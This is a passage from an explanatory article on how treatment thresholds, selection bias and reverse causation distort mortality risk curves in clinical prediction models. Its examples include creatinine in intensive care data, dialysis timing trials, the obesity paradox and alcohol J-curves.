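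Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight versions of this process, combining four kinds of treatment benefit with strict or loose use of a threshold. The treatment could flatten the risk, limit it, lower the measurement itself or give a constant benefit. Every resulting artefact was either a jump or a change of direction.

In their main version, treated patients all have the same risk, however bad their measurement. Treating someone too early can therefore do harm, and the one best threshold is where untreated risk rises above treated risk. Suppose treated patients have a 15% risk and untreated risk climbs from 5% to 40% as the measurement worsens. If doctors start treatment when untreated risk reaches 15%, the curve rises to 15% and stays there. If they wait until untreated risk is 25%, the curve climbs to 25% and then drops to 15%, and patients just below the threshold carry up to 10 percentage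 points of avoidable risk. If they start when untreated risk is 8%, the curve jumps from 8% to 15%.

If the risk of death drops as values worsen past the treatment threshold, that means treatment helps patients at the threshold, and it would presumably help some of those just below it. This alone doesn't show that the threshold should move, because a curve for death leaves out cost and non-fatal harm.

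The simulations show that treatment can produce these shapes. But a default code or a mixture of units can also produce a peak, so the simulations don't prove that treatment caused any particular shape.

### Creatinine, sodium, urea and age

For real evidence, Lengerich and colleagues used the 1980s pneumonia data and three versions of the MIMIC database. MIMIC-II has 24,509 hospitalisations, MIMIC-III has 27,349 and MIMIC-IV has 76,540. They kept only patients admitted to intensive care, and only inputs available in at least two of the versions, and fitted an EBM to each. These are the four patterns they discuss:

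| Input | Pattern | Change from older to newer data |
|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen | Risk rises steeply from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then stays flat up to 100 | The steep rise has shrunk |
| Age | Risk jumps up at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | The first three jumps have smoothed out, but the one at 80 remains |
| Sodium | Risk rises above 145 mEq/L, then falls from 150 | Present in all three versions |
| Creatinine | Risk is highest at 3 to 5 mg/dL, then falls sharply | Stronger in MIMIC-IV than in MIMIC-III |

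Patients with sodium above 155 mEq/L, a severe excess, had a lower predicted risk than patients at 145, the upper edge of the healthy range. For creatinine in MIMIC-IV, the paper even reports a lower risk at severely raised levels than at healthy ones. APACHE II and SOFA, two scores that intensive care doctors use to judge severity, both have a cutoff at 3.5 mg/dL, about where the creatinine curve peaks.

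The pneumonia data give a similar urea curve, in which risk rises rapidly from 30 to 40 mg/dL and plateaus from 40 to 80. The change at 40 was sharper in men, while risk in women rose continuously from 30 to 50. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that doctors followed a threshold more strictly when treating men. The formula predicts a plateau when growing danger and wider use of treatment roughly cancel out.

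Some of the jumps fit the treatment explanation less well. A helpful treatment that starts below a systolic blood pressure of 80 mmHg should make risk drop there. Risk instead rises suddenly, and Lengerich and colleagues read this as a sign of a treatment threshold. For a threshold to cause this rise, the treatment would have to do harm, or patients just above 80 mmHg would have to be getting better care. Risk also jumps up at age 80, but a natural explanation is that doctors may hold back intensive treatment from patients over 80, so p falls as x rises. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that changing how doctors treat elderly patients could reduce this jump.

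Comparisons over time across the three MIMIC versions also need some care. Lengerich and colleagues describe the versions as spanning three decades, but the data start in the early 2000s and MIMIC-IV ends in 2019. MIMIC-III extends MIMIC-II, so many patients appear in both, and a bend found in both is not independent evidence. The age curve may have become smoother because care improved, as the paper proposes, but the newest dataset is also about three times as large, which reduces noise.

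### Does the treatment cause the fall?

Lengerich and colleagues support the explanation with treatment records from MIMIC-IV. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow, round-the-clock form of dialysis, rises sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6 mg/dL. Patients with sodium levels around 150 mEq/L get more water and electrolyte replacement, which includes 5% dextrose, sterile water and half-strength saline.

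This is weaker evidence than it looks, because doctors give more of nearly every relevant treatment to patients with worse results. The treatment rate would therefore rise even if the treatment saved no lives. The records show that p rises, but the bend also depends on e. If e is zero, observed risk equals underlying risk at every value of p.

The changes in therapy and risk only partly line up. More frequent therapy above 6 mg/dL fits a fall in risk above 5 reasonably well, but the increase at 3 mg/dL comes just where risk is reaching its highest level. The increase in continuous therapy also cannot explain why the pneumonia patients' creatinine curve peaks at about the same value, because they were in hospital in 1987 and 1988, when continuous therapy was still uncommon. Ordinary dialysis was well established by then and might have had the same effect.

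A more direct test is to look only at treated patients. In *Association between predialysis creatinine and mortality in acute kidney injury patients*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied 1,600 people in US intensive care units who all received dialysis after their kidneys failed suddenly. Since p is 1 for everyone, differences in the treatment rate can't bend the curve. Yet 44.9% of patients with a creatinine below 4 mg/dL died within 30 days, against 21.9% of those at 4 or above. The pattern was the same in 694 patients from MIMIC-III.

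The patients with lower creatinine were sicker in other ways. More of them needed drugs to keep up their blood pressure (54% against 31%) and a ventilator (88% against 67%). That makes sense, because a doctor who starts dialysis at a creatinine of 2 or 3 mg/dL usually has another reason, such as a dangerous build-up of fluid. After adjustment for these and many other differences, the odds of death were still 77% higher in the low-creatinine group (95% confidence interval 29% to 142%).

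The study shows that a large fall in risk with rising creatinine can appear without any change in the treatment rate. It doesn't refute the treatment explanation for patients in general, because Chang and colleagues looked only at people who had dialysis, so their low-creatinine patients were the ones doctors were most worried about.

### Rival explanations for the creatinine peak

Some people with very high creatinine have been on dialysis for years. Their kidneys hardly work, so their creatinine is high even when they are stable, and a high reading on admission need not mean a new crisis. *Outcomes of Chronic Hemodialysis Patients in the Intensive Care Unit* (Chan and Ostermann, 2013) reviews studies that compare these patients with people who need dialysis because of sudden kidney failure. In one study, 11% of the long-term patients died in intensive care, compared with 57% of the acute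 patients. In a larger study of 797 long-term and 1,847 acute patients, the figures were 20.8% and 54.1%. About three-quarters of the acute patients in the larger study had more than two other failing organs, compared with about a quarter of the long-term patients.

A change in the mix of these two groups is enough to make the overall death rate fall. Suppose long-term patients make up 10% of people at one creatinine level and 60% at a higher level. With the death rates from the larger study, the overall rate falls from 50.8% at the first level to 34.1% at the second, even though neither group's risk has changed.

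Long-term dialysis patients are safer only in comparison with acute ones. They arrive in intensive care sicker than people without kidney failure, and more of them die there (26.3% against 20.8% in a large UK database). But two studies in the review found that their one-year death rate was similar to other patients' after adjusting for age and severity. Since a GAM also adjusts for its other inputs, its curve could show long-term dialysis patients at about the same risk as people with healthy kidneys.

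In a sense this is still a treatment effect, because people whose kidneys don't work would soon die without dialysis. But the treatment began long before the admission, so a peak that comes from long-term dialysis is not evidence that a patient with sudden kidney failure and a creatinine of 3.5 would benefit from starting dialysis today.

Long-term dialysis can't be the whole explanation, since Chang and colleagues excluded patients who were on it and still found higher mortality at lower creatinine. Muscle mass may also contribute. Creatinine comes from muscle, so a frail patient with little muscle can have badly damaged kidneys and only a moderately high level. Among patients with failing kidneys, a higher creatinine may partly be a sign of strength. In *The effects of muscle mass and quality on mortality of patients*, researchers used CT scans to measure muscle area in 2,200 people on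 continuous therapy at eight medical centres. Patients with more muscle relative to their body mass index were less likely to die.

Extra fluid also lowers creatinine by diluting it. If someone with 40 litres of body water retains another 10 litres, a creatinine of 5 mg/dL becomes 4. The extra fluid is itself dangerous, so dilution gives high-risk patients lower creatinine readings. Chang and colleagues found fluid overload in 30% of their low-creatinine group and 14% of the other group. But dilution probably doesn't fully explain the higher mortality at low creatinine either. *Fluid balance-adjusted creatinine at initiation of continuous venovenous hemofiltration and mortality* reanalyses a randomised trial and corrects each creatinine value for fluid. Patients with a corrected creatinine below about 4.1 mg/dL still had higher mortality, even after adjustment for age, weight and race. The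 paper attributes this to these patients having less muscle, starting treatment at an earlier stage, or both.

Different data would separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Data needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment during the stay | Start time of each treatment and the last creatinine before it | The peak shifts between hospitals that start treatment at different levels |
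| Long-term dialysis | Record of dialysis before admission | The peak disappears without these patients |
| Muscle mass | Cystatin C, or muscle area on CT | Risk rises steadily with cystatin C but peaks with creatinine |
| Dilution | Fluid in and out before the blood test | The peak shrinks when creatinine is corrected for fluid |

Cystatin C is a protein that the kidneys also clear from the blood, but its level depends much less on muscle. In its draft guideline on acute kidney injury, the international kidney disease body KDIGO (2026) suggests using cystatin C where creatinine is less accurate, but routine records often lack it. A history of long-term dialysis is much easier to get, usually from diagnosis codes, so refitting the model without patients who have one is the place to start. Refitting without urea, which overlaps with creatinine, is also worthwhile.

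### Would earlier treatment save lives?

Lengerich and colleagues see the creatinine peak as an opportunity. They suggest that if continuous therapy protects patients with very high creatinine, using it more widely at lower levels might save more people. *Death by Round Numbers* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the work, linked the pattern to 8,000 excess deaths a year in the US. The 2025 article does not include that figure and calls for prospective studies to establish cause.

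Randomised trials have tested something very close to this suggestion. The largest, STARRT-AKI, ran at 168 hospitals in 15 countries, and Bagshaw, Wald and colleagues (2020) analysed 2,927 of its critically ill patients with severe acute kidney injury. Their mean creatinine on entry was about 3.5 mg/dL, at the peak of the risk curve. In one group, doctors started kidney replacement therapy within 12 hours. In the other, they waited for a clear reason, such as high potassium, or for the injury to last more than 72 hours.

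| | Early start | Standard start |
|---|---|---|
| Received the therapy | 96.8% | 61.8% |
| Median time to start, if treated | 6.1 hours | 31.1 hours |
| Died within 90 days | 43.9% | 43.7% |
| Survivors still on dialysis at 90 days | 10.4% | 6.0% |

The relative risk of death was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.09). If the therapy removed 60% of everyone's risk, as in the invented example, raising the treatment rate from 61.8% to 96.8% would have cut deaths from 43.7% to about 29%. Using the most favourable end of the interval, q = 0.93, in the earlier formula gives an e of only about 18%. A later *Bayesian reanalysis of the Standard versus Accelerated Initiation of Renal-Replacement Therapy* trial found no important difference in deaths with either optimistic or pessimistic starting assumptions.

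Most other trials also found no clear benefit from starting early. In AKIKI, with 620 patients, 48.5% died after an early start and 49.7% after a late one, and in IDEAL-ICU, with 488 patients in septic shock, 58% and 54% died, according to *Optimising the timing of renal replacement therapy in acute kidney injury*. The exception is ELAIN, which found a clear benefit. *Renal Replacement Techniques in Septic Shock* notes that it had only 231 patients, nearly all surgical, at a single centre. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Selection of timing of continuous renal replacement therapy*, pooled 12 trials of continuous therapy. The relative risk of death within 28 days with an early start was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.06), so a modest benefit remains possible. Low blood pressure was 26% more common after an early start but, unlike in STARRT-AKI, fewer patients were still dependent on dialysis at discharge.

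All of this is consistent with dialysis working. STARRT-AKI left out patients who needed emergency dialysis, and each patient's doctor had to agree that waiting was acceptable. Dialysis may well save most people with dangerously high potassium and do nothing for someone whose kidneys would have recovered anyway. In that case e varies between patients, and its value for people who already get dialysis is no guide to its value for those who don't. Qi and colleagues also cite a trial, AKIKI 2, in which an even longer delay brought no benefit and possibly some harm.

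Observational data from the same hospital as the risk curves can give a different answer. *The early bird in renal rescue* (She, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) used MIMIC-IV to imitate a trial of early therapy. Among 943 patients with the most severe stage of kidney injury, those who started therapy had a higher crude death rate at 90 days (34.0% against 22.1%). After the groups were weighted to make them comparable, early therapy appeared to cut the death rate at any given time by 44%. In a broader group of 7,607 patients, one statistical method showed a benefit and two others showed none, or even harm. Because the answer depends so much on the adjustment, the randomised trials deserve more weight.

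For creatinine, the evidence therefore suggests that starting therapy earlier would not flatten the peak. The trials are not relevant to sodium, where the case for treatment rests on the rise in fluid replacement. That measure is somewhat imprecise because it includes potassium phosphate, which corrects low phosphate or potassium, not high sodium.

### Plotting and stratifying by treatment

An analyst who suspects that treatment explains a drop in risk should first plot the share of patients treated against the input, using the same bins as the risk curve. If treatment is the explanation, that share has to rise around the point where risk falls. The minimum value of e then shows whether the treatment would have to be implausibly strong to produce the drop.

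Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so the timing of the test matters. Many models use the average or worst value from the first day or two, and the pneumonia data cover the first 48 hours. If a patient arrives with a level of 7 mg/dL and dialysis lowers it to 3.5 before the recorded test, a very sick person is plotted in the middle of the curve and helps create the peak. The plot should therefore use the last value before treatment began, and count only treatment that came afterwards.

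The analyst can then draw the risk curve separately for treated and untreated patients. In the invented example, the untreated risks are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the treated risks at levels 2 to 4 are 8%, 12% and 16%. Both curves rise, and only the combined curve has a peak. Finding this pattern in real data supports the treatment explanation.

Failing to find it is much less conclusive. At low values, doctors treat mainly patients who are doing badly for some other reason, which can make the treated curve fall, as in the study by Chang and colleagues. At high values, the untreated group may include people whom doctors judged too ill to benefit, which makes the untreated curve too steep. Adjusting for other signs of severity helps, but only for the signs that someone recorded.

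### Comparing eras and hospitals

If a treatment threshold causes a bend, the bend should move when the threshold does. Suppose one hospital usually starts dialysis at a creatinine of 3 mg/dL and another at 5 mg/dL. If dialysis causes the bend, risk should start to fall at a lower creatinine in the first hospital. If muscle mass causes it, there is no reason to expect that difference. The same comparison works within one hospital before and after its guidelines change, as long as the laboratory methods and the kinds of patients stay the same.

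Several recent cohorts show how much these curves vary, though not why:

- In *Trajectory models of serum creatinine and 28-day mortality in critically ill patients*, which covers people with sepsis and type 2 diabetes, risk rises up to about 3 mg/dL and then levels off, with wide error bands.
- *Admission creatinine and outcomes in very elderly critically ill patients* finds no bend among 952 patients. But the highest third began at just 1.40 mg/dL, so there were probably few patients in the range where the peak would be.
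- *Predictive performance of blood urea nitrogen, cystatin C, and their ratio* reports that the risk of death in sepsis flattened above a urea nitrogen of about 58 mg/dL in one group of patients but rose in a roughly straight line in a second group from elsewhere.

To link such differences to treatment, an analyst would need the treatment rates in each group. The models should also use the same inputs.

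### Regression discontinuity

When doctors follow a treatment threshold closely, regression discontinuity is a stronger method. It compares patients just below the threshold with patients just above it. Someone with a value of 2.9 is almost as ill as someone with 3.0, so if only the second gets the treatment, comparing such patients is close to running a randomised trial.

The analyst fits one line to the outcomes on each side, using only patients near the threshold, and measures the gap where the lines meet it. If the threshold changes the treatment rate without taking it from 0% to 100%, the gap in outcomes has to be divided by the gap in treatment:

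effect = (risk just above - risk just below) / (share treated just above - share treated just below)

Suppose that at the threshold the share of patients treated rises from 20% to 60% and the risk of death falls from 25% to 21%. Treatment then lowers the risk by 4/0.4 = 10 percentage points for patients whose treatment depended on which side of the threshold they were on. This result does not apply to patients whom doctors would have treated, or left untreated, either way.

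The method depends on several conditions:

- The treatment rate must actually jump at the threshold. A gradual rise is not enough.
- Nothing else that affects the outcome may change at the same point. If the same result also triggers a transfer to intensive care, the gap measures both.
- Doctors and patients must not be able to choose the side. A nurse who rounds a blood pressure of 82 down to 80, or a doctor who repeats a test until it crosses the line, breaks this condition. A histogram with too many patients on one side is a warning sign.
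- Other characteristics, such as age and earlier illnesses, should run smoothly through the threshold. The analyst can check this by treating each of them as if it were the outcome, since a treatment cannot change a patient's age.
- The threshold should come from a guideline or a treatment protocol, not from a jump in the risk curve.

It also takes a lot of patients. Even a simple comparison of the two sides requires about 1,700 patients on each side, all close to the threshold, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 25% to 21%, and fitting lines requires more.

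Creatinine is a poor candidate for comparing patients just below and just above a treatment threshold. The decision to start dialysis also depends on potassium, acidity, urine output and fluid, so the treatment rate may climb quickly around 3 mg/dL without jumping. Age 80 is better in one way, since nobody can change their age to get a different treatment. But if hospitals also become more reluctant to admit people to intensive care at 80, the patients just under and just over 80 are no longer comparable. The analyst should check whether the number of intensive care admissions changes at 80 before comparing deaths.

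## Selection, frailty and reverse causation

How patients enter a dataset can bend a risk curve even if they all get the same treatment. A hospital database contains only people whom a doctor admitted, and a study of heart failure contains only people who developed it. If the input on the horizontal axis affects who is included, very sick patients may be more common at one end of the curve. Illness can also change the measurement itself, for example when a dying person loses weight. As with coding errors and treatment effects, testing a bend on new patients does not reveal these problems.

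The best-studied case is body mass index (BMI), weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Obesity, a BMI of 30 or more, makes people more likely to develop heart failure. Yet obese patients with heart failure die less often than thinner ones, a pattern researchers call the obesity paradox.

### How selection makes a harm look protective

In a hypothetical population of 100,000 people, 30% are obese and, independently, 10% have a hidden serious illness. The chance of heart failure is 1% for people with neither, 6% with obesity only, 20% with the illness only and 25% with both. Among heart failure patients, the baseline risk of death is 5%. Obesity adds 2 percentage points and the illness adds 30, so obesity raises the risk of death whether or not a patient has the illness.

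| | Obese | Not obese |
|---|---|---|
| People | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| Heart failure, with the illness | 750 | 1,400 |
| Heart failure, without the illness | 1,620 | 630 |
| Deaths among heart failure patients | 391 | 522 |
| Death rate among heart failure patients | 16.5% | 25.7% |

Non-obese people seldom get heart failure without the illness, so 69% of non-obese patients have it. Only 32% of obese patients do, because obesity causes many cases by itself. In the population as a whole, the order of risk is reversed, with 1.3% of obese people developing heart failure and dying, compared with 0.75% of the rest.

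Statisticians call this collider bias, because the effects of obesity and the illness "collide" in heart failure. A model that lacks the illness as an input will correctly forecast risks of 16.5% and 25.7% for these patients. But *Collider stratification bias II* (Banack, Mayeda and colleagues, 2024) points out that the difference is not the effect of obesity in any population, even the one that produced it. Becoming obese would raise a patient's risk by 2 percentage points. If the data included the illness, the model could compare obese and non-obese patients with the same illness status. It would find risks of 37% against 35% among patients with the illness, and 7% against 5% among those without it.

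### How strong the selection has to be

That example uses large effects. Suppose instead that obesity raises the chance of heart failure from 1% to 2%, the illness raises it to 3%, and both together raise it to 4%. Among heart failure patients, 18% of those with obesity and 25% of the others then have the illness, and both groups die at a rate of about 12.5%, so selection hides the harm but does not reverse it. If the two effects multiply, so that people with both have a 6% chance, the illness is equally common in both groups and there is no bias.

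Sperrin, Candlish and colleagues (2016), in *Collider Bias Is Only a Partial Explanation for the Obesity Paradox*, calculated the bias for a wide range of effect sizes. When obesity truly multiplied the odds of death by 2.7, it appeared protective only in extreme cases, such as when obesity's effect on the disease and a hidden factor's effects on both the disease and death each multiplied the odds by about 20. Even then, the apparent protection was small. They argue that a full reversal requires either a true harm too small to matter or a hidden factor so strong that researchers would be unlikely to miss it.

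The argument is weaker for modest harms. In the worked example, obesity multiplies the odds of death by only about 1.4 among patients without the illness. A harm of that size is easier to reverse but still worth knowing about. Sperrin and colleagues also modelled only one hidden factor, but real patients may have several.

### Small babies whose mothers smoke

The same bias can arise even when the data include everyone, if the model adjusts for the shared effect. Smoking in pregnancy lowers birth weight and raises infant mortality. But the epidemiologist Yerushalmy found that among low-birth-weight babies, those whose mothers smoked died less often. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* reports that above about 3,000 g the babies of smokers died more often, and that later studies found similar crossovers between twins and single babies, and between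 babies of mothers with and without high blood pressure.

*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes VanderWeele's explanation of why small babies die less often if their mothers smoked. Smoking is probably why a smoker's baby is small, whereas a non-smoker's small baby must have another cause, possibly a birth defect, which is far more dangerous. Suppose that in every 1,000 births, 20 babies are small because of a defect and 6 of them die. Among smokers, another 80 are small because of smoking, and 4 of those die. The death rate among small babies is then 10% for smokers and 30% for non-smokers, although smoking has added four deaths.

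Including both smoking and birth weight in a model can make smoking look protective among low-birth-weight babies. An additive model has only one smoking effect for all babies, so it would average over this reversal, while a model with pairwise interactions could show it. Dropping birth weight gives a better estimate of the total harm from smoking but may make predictions less accurate.

Researchers still disagree about how to handle these curves. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* describes the same problem with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which appears to protect babies directly while harming them through early birth. *Towards a unified perinatal theory* discusses a rival approach, which divides the deaths at, say, 30 weeks by all the fetuses still in the womb at that point instead of by the babies born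 then. The curves then no longer cross. This approach suits questions about pregnancies, but a doctor treating a newborn in intensive care still needs the risk among babies already born.

### The paradox in heart failure patients

Sunderland, Asselin and colleagues (2026), in *Body Mass Index, Clinical Outcomes, and Mortality in Heart Failure*, studied 496,678 volunteers in the UK Biobank health study, 14,366 of whom later developed heart failure. In the whole cohort, overweight (BMI 25 to 30) and obese people died at higher rates than people of normal weight, but among those with heart failure, overweight and mildly obese people died at lower rates.

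Adjusting for smoking, diabetes, high blood pressure and other common risk factors made the apparent protection stronger. One likely reason is that obesity does harm partly through diabetes and high blood pressure, so adjusting for them removes some of that harm from the estimate and leaves the selection bias. The team's genetic analysis suggests harm in heart failure patients too, but such methods cannot yet show the shape of the BMI curve, as Wade, Hamilton and colleagues (2023) warn in *Challenges in undertaking non-linear Mendelian randomization*.

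Adjusting for how ill the patients were had the opposite effect in a study of 957 people admitted to hospital in Geneva with acute heart failure. *Overweight and obesity association with mortality in patients with heart failure* (Garin, Carballo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37% of normal-weight patients died within two years, compared with 26% of overweight and 22% of obese patients. Each extra BMI point was associated with a 4% lower death rate. Adjusting for age, sex and other diseases reduced this difference to 3%, and adding NT-proBNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain, reduced it to zero. NT-proBNP averaged 10,700 pg/ml in normal-weight patients and 4,500 pg/ml in obese patients.

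Garin and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that age, other diseases and severity explain the paradox completely. Obese people tend to have less NT-proBNP at the same severity, so an obese patient may be sicker than a thin one with an equal level, and adjusting for NT-proBNP could make obesity look worse than it is. The confidence interval also runs from a 4% lower death rate per BMI point to a 2% higher one. At the favourable end, five extra points would mean an 18% lower death rate.

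Similar patterns appear in other groups of patients. *Outcomes in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation Stratified by Body Mass Index* (2026) found lower crude mortality in obese patients. After adjustment, a higher BMI was still associated with lower mortality among patients who were not obese, but not among those who were. In *Body mass index, diabetes, inflammation and survival in COVID-19* (2026), hospital patients with a higher BMI died less often. But the paper also cites a New York study of 5,279 patients in which BMI was associated with hospital admission, and this kind of bias starts with such an association.

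### Illness that changes the measurement

In reverse causation, the illness that will kill the patient has already changed the model's input. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people have a BMI of 24 and 1,000 have a BMI of 28. In each group, 10% develop an undiagnosed cancer, lose four BMI points and have a 40% risk of death. Among the others, 5% of those with a BMI of 24 die, as do 8% of those with a BMI of 28.

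| BMI | Death rate by current BMI | Death rate by BMI before the illness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | nobody in this group |
| 24 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 28 | 8.0% | 11.2% |

A BMI of 28 looks safest on the current measurement because everyone at 28 who fell ill has dropped to 24. Grouping people by their earlier BMI puts the groups back in the right order.

In *Body Mass Index at Diagnosis, Prediagnostic Weight Loss, and Survival*, Mandic, Wankhede and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in 5,521 people with colorectal cancer in south-west Germany. The patients recalled their weight at diagnosis and at ages 20, 30, 40 and so on, so the team could estimate how much weight each had lost since 5 to 14 years before diagnosis. Normal-weight patients had typically lost 4.8%, and overweight patients nothing. The results are hazard ratios, which compare death rates at any given time. A ratio below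 1 means a lower death rate than among normal-weight patients.

| BMI at diagnosis | Adjusted for other risk factors | Also adjusted for weight loss |
|---|---|---|
| Overweight (25 to 30) | 0.89 (0.81 to 0.98) | 0.95 (0.87 to 1.05) |
| Obese (30 to 35) | 0.90 (0.79 to 1.02) | 1.01 (0.89 to 1.15) |
| Obese (35 or more) | 0.89 (0.71 to 1.11) | 1.06 (0.84 to 1.33) |

Losing more than 10% of body weight was associated with a death rate about 54% higher, regardless of the patient's BMI. People who had dropped from overweight to normal weight did worse than those who had always been normal weight (hazard ratio 1.35), while those who stayed overweight did about as well as the always-normal group. The initial advantage was small, so there was little to explain, but the estimates moved in the direction that reverse causation predicts.

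Laboratory values can mislead in the same way. Cancer, severe infection and malnutrition can lower cholesterol, a failing heart can lower blood pressure, and months of illness can lower creatinine by wasting the muscle that produces it. Models may therefore show higher risk at low values of these inputs. In the pneumonia data, muscle loss could explain at least part of the higher risk at creatinine levels below 1 mg/dL. Low blood pressure is harder to interpret because it can also cause death directly, by depriving the organs of blood.

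Incomplete coding can add to the problem. *Unpacking the Obesity Paradox in Lung Cancer* (2026) found fewer deaths among US hospital patients whose records contained an obesity code. But hospitals often leave that code out. The model would then be comparing patients coded as obese with a mixture of healthy patients, patients who have become very thin from the cancer, and obese patients without the code.

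### Drinkers who quit because they were ill

Plots of death rates against alcohol consumption often look like a J, with a higher risk for non-drinkers than for light drinkers and the highest risk for heavy drinkers. Some non-drinkers gave up drinking because of poor health, and their deaths can raise the left end of the curve.

*Association Between Daily Alcohol Intake and Risk of All-Cause Mortality* (Zhao, Stockwell and colleagues, 2023) combined 107 cohort studies with 4.8 million participants. Only 21 of the studies compared drinkers with people who had never drunk alcohol. Before adjustment, people who drank up to 25 g of alcohol a day had a 15% lower risk of death than abstainers. After adjustment for faulty comparison groups and other study features, their risk was 7% lower, and the confidence interval (15% lower to 1% higher) now included no difference. Former drinkers had a 26% higher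 risk.

A rough calculation shows how much it matters to group former drinkers with lifetime abstainers. In the US cohort that Srivatsa, Farkouh and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Reassessing alcohol consumption and cardiovascular disease by addressing bias in observational data*, 24.1% of people were former drinkers and 20.6% were lifetime abstainers, so former drinkers made up 54% of all non-drinkers. If former drinkers have a 26% higher risk than lifetime abstainers, the average risk among all non-drinkers is 14% higher than among lifetime abstainers. Drinkers with the same risk as lifetime abstainers would then appear to have a 12% lower risk than non-drinkers.

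Srivatsa and colleagues fitted four models to this cohort. These are their hazard ratios for a heart attack among moderate drinkers (8 to 14 drinks a week), based on the more than 6,100 people with complete data:

| Comparison group | Former drinkers | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All non-drinkers | In the comparison group | 0.57 (0.33 to 0.98) |
| Lifetime abstainers | Separate group | 0.53 (0.29 to 0.95) |
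| Occasional drinkers | Separate group | 0.78 (0.44 to 1.37) |
| Occasional drinkers | Returned to their old drinking group | 0.64 (0.38 to 1.06) |

The last model counts any harm to former drinkers against the drinking group they started in, as a trial would for people who stop taking a drug. The paper concludes that correcting for bias weakens the apparent protection. For heart attacks, however, most of the weakening came from changing the comparison group. Separating out former drinkers did not weaken the apparent protection, and returning them to their original groups moved the estimate back towards protection. The last model also has an odd bend, with estimates of 1.46 for light drinkers (2 to 7 drinks a week) and 0.64 for moderate drinkers. The paper suggests that alcohol's effects on clotting and blood vessels might offset its harms at moderate doses, but the intervals are wide and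 a simple dose effect would not produce that pattern.

Studies that count former drinkers separately generally find them at higher risk. Among 4,582 British men averaging about 76 years old, former drinkers had a 21% higher risk of death than light drinkers, while lifelong non-drinkers showed no clear difference, according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Alcohol drinking and mortality in older men* (2026). *Trajectories of alcohol consumption in relation to all‐cause mortality*, which used drinking histories of heart patients over 35 years, reports a hazard ratio of 1.74 for former drinkers compared with steady moderate drinkers, although it included only 82 former drinkers. The ratio for long-term abstainers was 1.13, which is consistent with no difference.

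The dispute over alcohol and mortality is still open. A Swedish study published in late 2026 followed 81,598 adults for 28 years and asked about their drinking in 1997, 2009 and 2019. Moderate drinkers died less often than light drinkers, according to the Hindustan Times' *Drinking more alcohol linked to lower death in new Swedish study* (2026), but abstainers had the lowest risk of all, according to Montor's *Alcool et mortalité, ce que montre vraiment un suivi sur 28 ans* (2026). People who quit because of illness would raise the abstainers' risk, so they cannot explain this pattern. People who cut down because of illness, without stopping, might explain the higher risk among light drinkers.

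### Checks and their limits

An analyst who suspects reverse causation can leave out deaths in the first year or two, assuming those people were already ill when measured. If half of the cancer deaths in the invented BMI example happen in the first year, leaving them out lowers the rate at a BMI of 24 from 8.5% to 6.6%, against 8.0% at 28. The order is now right, but the gap is still smaller than the true one of 5% against 8%. If only a quarter of the cancer deaths come that early, the rate at 24 is 7.6% and the curve is almost flat.

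Leaving out early follow-up is a weak check for slow diseases. Colorectal cancer typically exists for two to six years before diagnosis, and Mandic and colleagues' results changed only slightly when they left out the first year. *Individual and joint effects of overweight/obesity and the triglyceride−glucose index on mortality*, a study of people with type 2 diabetes, also warns that leaving out early deaths does not fully remove reverse causation. The check is useless for a model of death in hospital, because the early deaths are the outcome.

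Smoking lowers weight and raises the risk of death, so restricting the analysis to never-smokers removes another reason for deaths at low weights. In the colorectal cancer study, 31% of underweight patients smoked, compared with 13% of overweight ones. But among never-smokers the advantage of being overweight was, if anything, larger (hazard ratio 0.83), so smoking does not explain it. The restriction can also introduce bias because, as Wade and colleagues point out, BMI influences whether people smoke, which makes never-smokers a selected group.

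Earlier measurements deal with reverse causation more directly, if they predate the illness. Zhao and colleagues found higher risks for all groups of drinkers in cohorts that recruited people by the age of 50 and followed them past 60. For a hospital model, an analyst could look for outpatient results from a few years before admission. But only patients who were already seeing a doctor have such results, so restricting the analysis to them reintroduces selection. Recalled weights are also inexact, and very old measurements miss later changes that affected the patient's risk.

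Adjusting for frailty, a general loss of strength and reserve, can help when the input is a proxy for poor health, but few hospital databases record frailty well. Some frailty scores include weight loss, so using one in a study of weight partly adjusts for the input itself. If obesity contributes to frailty over the years, the adjustment also removes some of obesity's real harm from the estimate.

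One check for selection is to compare the curve for hospital patients with the curve for the general population. A bend that appears only among patients suggests selection, but the input may also act differently in people who have the disease. Sperrin and colleagues recommend fitting one model to the whole population and testing whether the effect differs between people with and without the disease. *Exploring the association between BMI and mortality in Australian women and men* did this for diabetes. Obesity was associated with higher mortality in the full cohort, and there was no sign that the effect differed in people with diabetes (p = 0.92). An analysis of only the people with diabetes could have suggested that obesity was unrelated to their mortality. The sample was too small to show whether selection was responsible.

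### The case that part of the paradox is real

Some researchers think these biases don't fully explain the apparent advantage of excess weight. Sperrin and colleagues note that earlier studies also found this advantage in the general population, where selection by disease cannot operate. However, reverse causation can still operate there, and the UK Biobank and Australian cohorts showed harm from excess weight.

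The review *Reverse epidemiology of obesity paradox* objects to critics who call BMI a poor measure of fat, because the evidence that obesity causes disease rests on the same measure. This is a fair point about consistency, but BMI may be a worse measure in sick people, since someone with heart failure can gain several kilograms of fluid while losing muscle. *The Impact of Cardio-Renal-Metabolic Profile in Dilated Cardiomyopathy* cites an analysis of 8,389 heart failure patients in which the obesity paradox was absent when the researchers used waist-to-height ratio instead of BMI.

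Cancer immunotherapy may offer better evidence for a biological effect of BMI. *Obesity and Cancer* (2026) reports that a higher BMI often goes with longer survival in patients taking drugs that block PD-1, a brake on immune cells, and that the link appears weaker or absent in patients who have only chemotherapy. Obesity may make PD-1 restrain immune cells more strongly, so blocking it would have a larger effect. Weight loss before diagnosis should distort the results in both groups, so it cannot easily explain the difference. But doctors do not choose between these treatments at random, and the results vary with the type of cancer and the design of the study.

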